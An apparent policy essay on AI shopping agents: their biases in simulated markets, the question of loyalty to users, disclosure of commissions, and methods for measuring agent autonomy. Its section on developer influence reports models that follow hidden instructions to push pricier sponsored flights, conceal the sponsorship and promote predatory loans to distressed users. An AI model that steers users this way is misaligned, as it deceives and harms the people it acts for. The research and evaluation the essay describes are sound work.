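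*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a different bias in a market simulated by Microsoft. AI assistants acted for customers who wanted particular Mexican dishes or building services, and other AI agents acted for the businesses. The assistants searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. A business's position in the search results had little effect on the leading models, but they accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

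Nobody in this market paid to be preferred, but the result suggests that a partner could gain an advantage just by having a fast API. If its offer arrives in a second and the agent needs two minutes to find a better one on a website, the agent may buy the partner's shoes before it finds the better offer.

More choice didn't reliably help the customers. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A partner's short list could therefore serve a user better than the whole web if it includes a good option.

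These models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have related problems on shopping sites. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents in nine mock marketplaces, where each task had one best product. Each marketplace had two versions with identical products and prices. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdowns and costs that appear late, to promote products other than the best one.

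Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version but only 17.3% of the time in the other version. GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort did best, but its rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In a separate test on the general retail site, sponsored placement alone reduced its score from 100% to 63.3%.

This is compatible with the finding that models penalize sponsored products. Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of the label on a product in a given position, whereas Li and colleagues also moved products up the page. An advertiser can gain much more from a higher position than the little it loses from the label.

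The test was harsher than ordinary shopping because the marketplace never promoted the best product, as a real shop sometimes will. But shops do have reasons to promote expensive products. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that a shopping site that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when customers buy a more expensive version. It describes a search for a headset on a well-known site where, with the results sorted by price, headphones began to outnumber accessories only on the seventh page.

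Some of these failures are fixable. With all eight techniques in use, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the retail site from 51.7% to 90.0%. More reasoning wasn't enough in a harder test with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, where the model stopped on the first page every time and never bought the best product. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% when Li and colleagues added software that made the agent state the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying.

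### When the developer has a stake

In these experiments, the influence came from the sellers, the shop or the model's own habits. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied influence from the company that runs the agent. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. Background instructions, which users wouldn't normally see, encouraged the models to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

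Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time.

In another test, the user asked for a specific flight that wasn't sponsored. Models often suggested a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they concealed the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. They didn't lie about prices or flight times.

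The researchers also varied the commission and the user's wealth, then modeled the value of a sale to the agent as

*U*(agent) = *βU*(user) + *γU*(company)

Here *β* and *γ* describe how much the model responds to each side's interests. This *β* is unrelated to the one for badges. A separate term measures the model's general tendency to recommend sponsored flights, which was moderate to high in most models. They also responded more consistently to the user's interests than to the size of the commission, so they seem to have been following an instruction to favor sponsors rather than trying to maximize the company's income.

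This experiment shows what models do when a developer asks for favoritism. It doesn't show that any developer has asked, and the models are about a year old. But a developer might be able to steer users with one sentence of instructions to its agent, without retraining it.

People may not notice when an agent steers their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot, and a fifth of the books were randomly made sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search page, 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and 61.2% with a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

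The persuaded participants weren't obviously worse off. They were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar for it, and the sponsored books were no worse on average because the researchers chose them at random. Sponsorship in a real shop isn't random, and a sponsored product may well cost more.

### Independence and loyalty need separate tests

An agent that needs no supervision can still serve someone else's interests. The agents in Li and colleagues' marketplaces worked without a user's help whether or not the site was steering them. A measure based only on user involvement would therefore give GPT-5.6 Sol the same score at 91.0% and at 53.8%. It would also give the highest score to an agent that bought the $112 shoes for a commission.

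An agent can have little independence and still choose entirely for the user's benefit. For example, it might ask the user about the budget, the brand and the delivery date, then ask again before paying.

An agent can favor a commercial partner even when it asks the user more questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent's choice of questions can serve commercial interests. For example, if the sponsored shoes have excellent cushioning and a high price, an agent could ask how much cushioning the user wants but never ask whether they would like to spend less. The user would then have a say in the decision, but the agent's choice of questions would already have biased it toward the sponsored shoes.

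To test an agent's independence, testers can keep the errand the same and count how often the user has to step in. To test its loyalty, they must also keep the available products the same, change only what someone else stands to gain, and check whether the agent's choice changes. For example, they could run the shoe errand 100 times with a commission on the $112 pair and 100 times without. If the agent bought that pair 60 times with the commission and 20 times without it, the commission would account for about 40 of the purchases.

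The comparison also helps to separate disloyalty from incompetence. An agent that always buys the first pair it finds would choose badly in both sets of runs, and it needs a better model or better software. If an agent changes its choice when its developer earns a commission, the problem is disloyalty, and a more capable model might only make the bias harder to detect.

### A duty of loyalty

One proposed remedy is to make developers legally responsible for their agents' loyalty to users. Lawyers and trustees already have a fiduciary duty, so they must put their clients' interests first and generally can't profit from their position without the client's informed consent. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for a similar standard for AI agents. Sally Hubbard proposes a less strict standard in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute.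 Under her proposal, policymakers would have to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a company.

It is unclear who should owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law of agency assumes one client and one representative, whereas an AI agent depends on the companies that trained the model, run it and built the app, and on the providers of its tools. The company that offers the agent to the user is probably the most practical choice, because it knows which commissions it receives. But it may not know why a partner's API listed the $112 shoes first.

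It is also hard to make an agent loyal to its user. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The Capitol Forum argues that if companies can't make their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release the agents rather than a reason not to regulate them. This argument is persuasive for an agent that recommends loans, but it seems too strict for one that buys paper towels and sometimes picks the wrong ones.

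A third objection to banning commissions is that they could pay for agents that are free to use. Under a ban, people who can't afford a subscription might have no agent. A narrower rule could allow commissions but forbid them from affecting the agent's choices. Regulators could check this with paired tests like the one for the shoes, and a court wouldn't have to decide which running shoes were best for a particular user.

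### Disclosure of payments

Disclosure is less intrusive, and the law already requires much of it. US regulators expect advertisers to disclose paid promotion clearly, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and tell users who is behind it and why they are seeing it.

These rules assume that a person sees the advertisement. When an agent gets its results through MCP, a "Sponsored" label is just text that the model reads and may leave out of its answer. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for advertising on 101,363 publicly accessible MCP endpoints (the addresses at which agents connect to servers) and found evidence of it on 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the advertisements they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led.

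One proposal is a standard annotation for each paid item that lists the advertiser, why the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's app could display this information regardless of what the model writes. Dishonest servers might leave it out, though one suggested safeguard is to check the declarations against the links themselves.

A more basic objection is that people may see a label and buy the product anyway. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books as sponsored. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The warning did help more people identify the promoted books.

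Disclosure helps even less if an agent buys shoes overnight under a standing permission, because nobody reads the label before the purchase. The developer could disclose its commissions when the user grants the permission and list them on the receipt. Those records would also help researchers and regulators, who are more likely than a shopper to notice that an agent keeps choosing the same partner.

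### A choice of agents

Competition might discipline developers if users could easily switch to an agent that served them better. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that the first successful agents will probably belong to platform companies and follow those companies' business interests. It argues for agents that users control and could run on their own hardware.

An agent without commercial partners earns no commissions that could sway its choices, but shops that admit only approved agents might block it. Users who want to buy from those shops might then have to use an agent that is less loyal to them.

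Users also need to be able to tell which agents act in their interest. In the e-book experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards that show how each agent responds to prices, positions and badges. Someone would have to keep the dashboards up to date, since one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash made it favor the top row instead of the bottom.

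Users can also protect themselves with better prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models tested, but most people won't know to add it. The paper also predicts that comparison services will limit how much extra a sponsored product can cost, because checking its price elsewhere with AI costs a fraction of a cent.

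Consulting a second agent could work well for running shoes, which many shops sell and which a user can return. It offers less protection to someone who urgently needs money. In one of the paper's tests, the user was in financial distress, and GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model promoted a sponsored predatory product in all 200 trials. Someone in that position is unlikely to consult a second agent, so the case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for loans than for shoes.

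## Measuring autonomy

Measuring how independently an agent works is harder than using a paired test to show whether a commission changes what it buys, because researchers first have to decide what to count. Some have recorded how long agents work in everyday use, some have read agents' code, and others have proposed tests in which a person stands by to help. Well-known tests of how long a task an AI model can complete are easy to mistake for measures of autonomy. Most of this work concerns coding agents, so it needs some adapting before it is much use for studying the shoe errand.

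### Agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the API that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. The API traffic covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't tell which requests belonged to the same session, so it analyzed each action separately.

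Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

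Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Counting only interruptions would therefore suggest that experienced users give the agent less autonomy, even though they let it work without approvals more often.

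Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The success rate matters because people might also intervene less if they gave up sooner or cared less about the result.

Anthropic also examined why Claude Code stops to consult its user. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it needed a password or some other access, and in 11% it asked for approval. A shopping agent would stop for similar reasons, but different parties would be responsible, and a single count of interventions would hide this. The agent might ask about cushioning because the user didn't mention it, ask for approval because the developer requires it, and ask for a two-factor code because the shop requires one.

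The length of a turn would be a poor measure of autonomy in shopping. In Steiner and colleagues' simulated shops, the browser agent took about five times as long as the MCP agent, so it would look about five times as autonomous only because it was slower. An agent that checked the price of one pair of shoes all night would look even more autonomous, though it would have almost nothing to decide. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy and notes that a more capable model might do the same work in less time.

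Consumer errands made up a small share of the API traffic. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and e-commerce for no more than a few percent. Claude rated the autonomy of each action from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Restaurant reservations scored about 3 or 4, while a group of cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7. On this scale, an agent that books the table its user asked for scores low even if it needs no help.

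Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. This is reassuring about agents in general, but it is weak evidence about shopping agents, because most clicks on a shop's website are harmless and even a reckless agent could have a low percentage of irreversible actions. Claude judged each action from the context of that action alone, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

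### Newer data and consumer data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and counts decisions as well as actions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

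This approach could work well for shopping. Choosing between a $112 pair and a $95 pair is a planning decision, while choosing which menu to open is an execution decision. Separating the two would stop a browser agent from appearing more autonomous just because websites have a lot of menus. Some decisions would be hard to classify because users might see them differently. For example, the choice of shop might be a minor detail to one user and the main point of the errand to another.

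These data are still about coding, and they leave out sessions that run without a person present. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes the use of OpenAI's Codex, which people know mainly as a coding tool.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest data on consumer agents. It covers the use of Perplexity's Comet between July and October 2025, and several of the researchers work for Perplexity. Shopping accounted for 10% of the requests that triggered the agent. The ten most common tasks included searching for products and summarizing information about them, but not buying them.

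We can't infer from this how autonomous Comet's assistant was, because Yang and colleagues classified what users asked for. They warn that a session can look automated when the user has delegated only part of the job. For example, someone might ask Comet to find running shoes and then place the order themselves. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses data on 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform, to describe who uses the platform's assistant and when, but that assistant mostly helps people explore their options.

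The most useful measure would be how many times a user has to step in per completed purchase, recorded with the reason for each intervention. OpenAI and Meta could probably get this from their records, since their agents already ask for approval inside their apps.

### Inspecting an agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed scoring an agent's autonomy without running it. They read its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls when it stops or asks for help. This costs less than testing the agent and avoids the risk that it will make an accidental purchase during a test. They score five attributes, two concerning the agent's impact and three concerning oversight.

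| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools chosen in advance | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the computer it runs on | Access to the internet and the computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on its length | Flexible, with no limit |
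| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers used this scheme on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for never consulting the user. All ten kept at least some logs.

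To check whether the researchers agreed with one another, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p* is how often the raters agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to assess.

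The low kappa of 0.30 may exaggerate the disagreement between raters. If each rater gave the highest score 80% of the time and the middle score 20%, they would agree by chance in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that they actually agreed in about 78%. That level of agreement is tolerable, but it's a weak basis for a legal requirement.

### When the limits are in a partner's API

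Code inspection works best when the developer sets the limits. If a shopping agent has to wait for approval before it pays, an inspector can probably find that rule in the code. The inspector can also see that the agent has a tool for completing a checkout.

An autonomy score based only on an agent's code can miss the retailer's rules, which are on the retailer's servers. The code may not show that the shop shows the agent only some of its products, rejects orders above a certain amount or plans to end access next month. Two agents with identical code would get the same score even if one shop let its agent buy anything and the other let its agent buy only one product.

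The method has a similar problem with browser agents, because the code may allow an agent to visit any website but won't show which websites block the agent. It's also unclear how to compare a few important approvals with many trivial ones. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every click, and suggest that the answer may depend on what the user is approving.

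Examining an agent's tools could also help measure its autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read information, analyze it or take actions. It also separated narrow tools, such as one that works with a particular API, from general ones, such as one that controls a browser. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because general tools became more popular.

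Those figures come from downloads, so they don't show how often agents used the tools or whether they asked the user first. Stein argues that tools determine what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. Reading a partner's list of tools would therefore fill one gap in a code inspection, but the inspector would still need to know the retailer's unpublished rules. For a commercial product such as Muse, the inspector would presumably also need the developer's permission to read the code.

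### Testing an agent with a user on standby

Feng and colleagues argue that code can't show how an agent and its user interact, so they propose an "assisted evaluation". A person, or another AI system playing the user, is available while the agent works. The aim is to find the least help with which the agent can reach a chosen success rate, *T*:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
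2. If it doesn't, the standby user starts giving approvals and other help typical of level 4, and keeps a record of it.
3. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches *T*.
4. The testers use the record to assign a level.

To save money, testers can start at the autonomy level they expect and then give the agent more or less help. For a dot that pays through ChatGPT Wallet, a first round without approvals would be pointless, because the dot can't complete a purchase until someone approves it. With approvals, it might succeed often enough to qualify for level 4.

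This test captures the user's experience more closely than code inspection does, and it also reflects limits in a partner's API, such as missing delivery dates. But the result depends on the threshold, *T*. If a browser agent completes 70% of its tasks with approvals alone and 88% when it can also ask about preferences, it would be at level 4 with *T* at 65% and at level 3 with *T* at 85%.

The level also doesn't show why the agent needed help. One agent may ask about every purchase because its developer is cautious, while another asks for help because it can't use a date picker. A better model would fix only the second problem. Testers could record a cause for each intervention, such as a developer's rule, a service's requirement, an unclear request or a mistake by the agent.

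*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a related measure called TCR@*k*, the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than *k* human interventions. TCR@0 is the agent's success rate without help, and TCR@∞ is its success rate with as much help as it requests. The paper applies the measure to agents that need approval when an action would break a security policy. For shopping, the measure's main advantage is that testers don't have to choose a single threshold or turn the result into a level.

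### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent acts at a particular level and no higher. The independent body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate, which other developers and agents could then look up. A shop might admit only agents certified at level 4 or below, so that it knows a user will sign off on consequential actions.

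A certificate would apply to an agent with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed, which could happen often. When OpenAI let dots sign in with saved passwords, it removed a step that users had done themselves. A browser agent's environment is the whole web, where shops change their pages and policies without telling the agent's developer. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor changes, but someone would still have to notice each change and decide whether it was minor.

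An assisted evaluation could also give a misleading result if the certifier relied on it alone. An agent that never asks its user anything and often buys the wrong shoes would fail the first round because its success rate is too low, so it wouldn't qualify for level 5. Yet it acts with no more supervision than a level 5 agent. Before certifying that an agent stays at level 4, the independent body would need to check that it waits for approval, including on tasks it gets wrong.

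### Why task length is a measure of capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "time horizon" of an AI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for a chart of the time horizons of successive models.

To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

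*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the predicted chance of success on an 8-minute task is about 94%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success.

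The test also leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes the API route from the browser route. The agent doesn't act for a customer with a credit card, and no shop can refuse to serve it. A model's time horizon would be the same whether a developer used the model in an agent that asks before every click or in one that never asks. We can use the time horizon to estimate whether a model can do a job, but not whether anyone will let it do the job alone.

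Anthropic compared METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of turns in Claude Code, where even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic thinks people give models less freedom than the models could handle. That may well be true, but the difference between these numbers doesn't measure it, because the time horizon is based on how long a person would take to do a task, while turn length is how long the agent ran.

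Time horizons may be especially uninformative for errands as short as buying shoes. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, which probably includes buying shoes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. If shopping follows the same pattern as software, which is far from certain, a 20-minute purchase may be hardly more difficult for an agent than a 5-minute one. A two-factor check or a badly designed calendar might add much more difficulty than the extra time does.

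METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

Performance in real workplaces also seems lower than the chart implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI estimate for unclear tasks and faulty tools. These data are more realistic than a benchmark, but they measure whether AI succeeds at a task, not what it is permitted to do.

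### A worked example

In this invented example, two agents receive the same 100 requests from a user. One uses partner APIs and can attempt 40 of them. It finishes 38, with one intervention each. The other uses a browser and can attempt 90, including those 40. It finishes 63, with an average of about 2.5 interventions each.

| Measure | API agent | Browser agent | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
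| Coverage | 40/100 = 40% | 90/100 = 90% | Browser |
| Success on attempted requests | 38/40 = 95% | 63/90 = 70% | API |
| Success on all requests | 38/100 = 38% | 63/100 = 63% | Browser |
| Interventions per finished request | 1 | 2.5 | API |

Each agent does better on two of the four measures. The API agent's developer could truthfully advertise that the agent succeeds 95% of the time and rarely interrupts its user, and the browser agent's developer could say that theirs gets far more done.

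Comparing 95% with 70% is also somewhat unfair, because the browser agent attempts more kinds of requests, some of which may be harder. Suppose it finishes 34 of the 40 requests that both agents can attempt, and 29 of the 50 that only it can attempt. Its success rate on the shared requests is then 85%, so the gap is 10 points instead of 25.

An average can also hide how much patience an agent requires. Suppose 14 of the browser agent's finished requests took one intervention, 20 took two, 12 took three and 17 took four, for a total of 158. We can then calculate TCR@*k* for both agents:

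| Most interventions the user will accept | API agent finishes | Browser agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 14% |
| 2 | 38% | 34% |
| 3 | 38% | 46% |
| 4 | 38% | 63% |

Neither agent finishes any task without user intervention. The API agent gets more done than the browser agent when the user will accept at most two interventions, but less when the user will accept three.

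We can also estimate which agent saves more time. Suppose each errand would take the user 8 minutes, and the user does whatever the agent doesn't finish. The user then has 62 errands left with the API agent and 37 with the browser agent. Those 25 fewer errands save the user 200 minutes, but the browser agent requires 120 more interventions. It saves more time overall if each intervention takes less than 100 seconds. If every failed attempt also took two interventions, the limit would drop to about 70 seconds.

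### A profile instead of a single score

These measures can rank the same agents differently, so it makes sense to report them separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents with a profile of four properties, including autonomy. A profile for shopping agents could start with the four measures in the worked example and add three more entries.

The first is the share of consequential actions the agent takes without approval. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents for chemistry, suggests a similar calculation:

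*R* = *N*(gates) / *N*(decisions)

*R* is *N*(gates)/*N*(decisions), where *N*(gates) is the number of points where a person must be involved and *N*(decisions) is the number of consequential decisions. If each gate covers one decision, the share of decisions made without approval is 1 − *R*. Suppose the API agent has to give the shop an address and pay for the shoes, and the user approves only the payment. Half of its decisions are unapproved. The browser agent might make five decisions, which are to create an account, accept the shop's terms, provide an address, provide a phone number, and pay. If the user approves the new account and the payment, 60% are unapproved. In this example, the browser agent asks for more approvals than the API agent but also makes more decisions without approval.

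This figure depends on which actions count as consequential, so testers should agree on a list beforehand. They should also check whether people review requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are just a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. Testers can also show people incorrect proposals to see whether they notice the errors, while blocking the resulting actions. For the shoe errand, the card might show size 9.5.

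The second entry lists who can block the agent and how much of its work each party can stop. A browser agent can usually try another shop, but it may still lose a lot of its work if a large one blocks it. In Yang and colleagues' data, Amazon's website accounted for 3.5% of all agent requests, while shopping as a whole accounted for 10%.

The third entry is whose interests the agent's choices serve. A profile could list the developer's commissions and report the result of a paired test like the one for the shoes. Without this entry, an agent that favors a partner without telling the user could still have an excellent profile.

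### Whether a profile is too complicated for regulation

Regulators might prefer a single level to a profile with seven entries. A rule such as "agents at level 4 or above need insurance" is easy to understand, and courts could use levels to decide who pays for a mistake, as Interface proposes. A profile is harder to turn into a rule, and companies would be tempted to publicize only the entries that make them look good.

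Instead of combining the entries, regulators could set rules for individual ones, such as requiring approval before any action the user can't undo, or requiring developers to disclose their commissions. These rules would address particular harms more directly than a level could. Feng and colleagues give an example of how levels can mislead. An agent that can earn money by itself may be at a higher level than one that needs a simple approval to do so, but the risks are similar if users readily give that approval.

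There is also some evidence that low autonomy isn't enough to prevent failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyzes 695 documented incidents and identifies 12 ways that interactions between people and agents fail. All 12 occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compares. What users could see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup. Incident reports don't show how often each kind of agent fails, so less autonomous agents may still be safer on average.

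A single level is also less simple than it looks, because researchers number and name the levels differently. Feng and colleagues put collaboration at level 2, while a scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, puts it at level 3. A law would have to specify the scale and how to test for each level, which might make a single level nearly as complicated as a profile.

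Combining measures into one score can hide serious problems. A system that blocks every action stops all the unwanted ones but completes none of the necessary ones, and its combined score might still look good. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separately reports how many unwanted actions a system blocks and how many necessary ones it completes.

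Shoppers may still want a simple label, since few people will read a full profile before buying something. A regulator could calculate one from the profile, using published weights and a standard set of tasks so that companies can't choose tasks that flatter their agents. But nobody can work out from a label like "level 4" how often an agent fails or who pays its developer. To keep costs down for small companies, the regulator could require full profiles only for agents that can spend money, share personal information or send messages.
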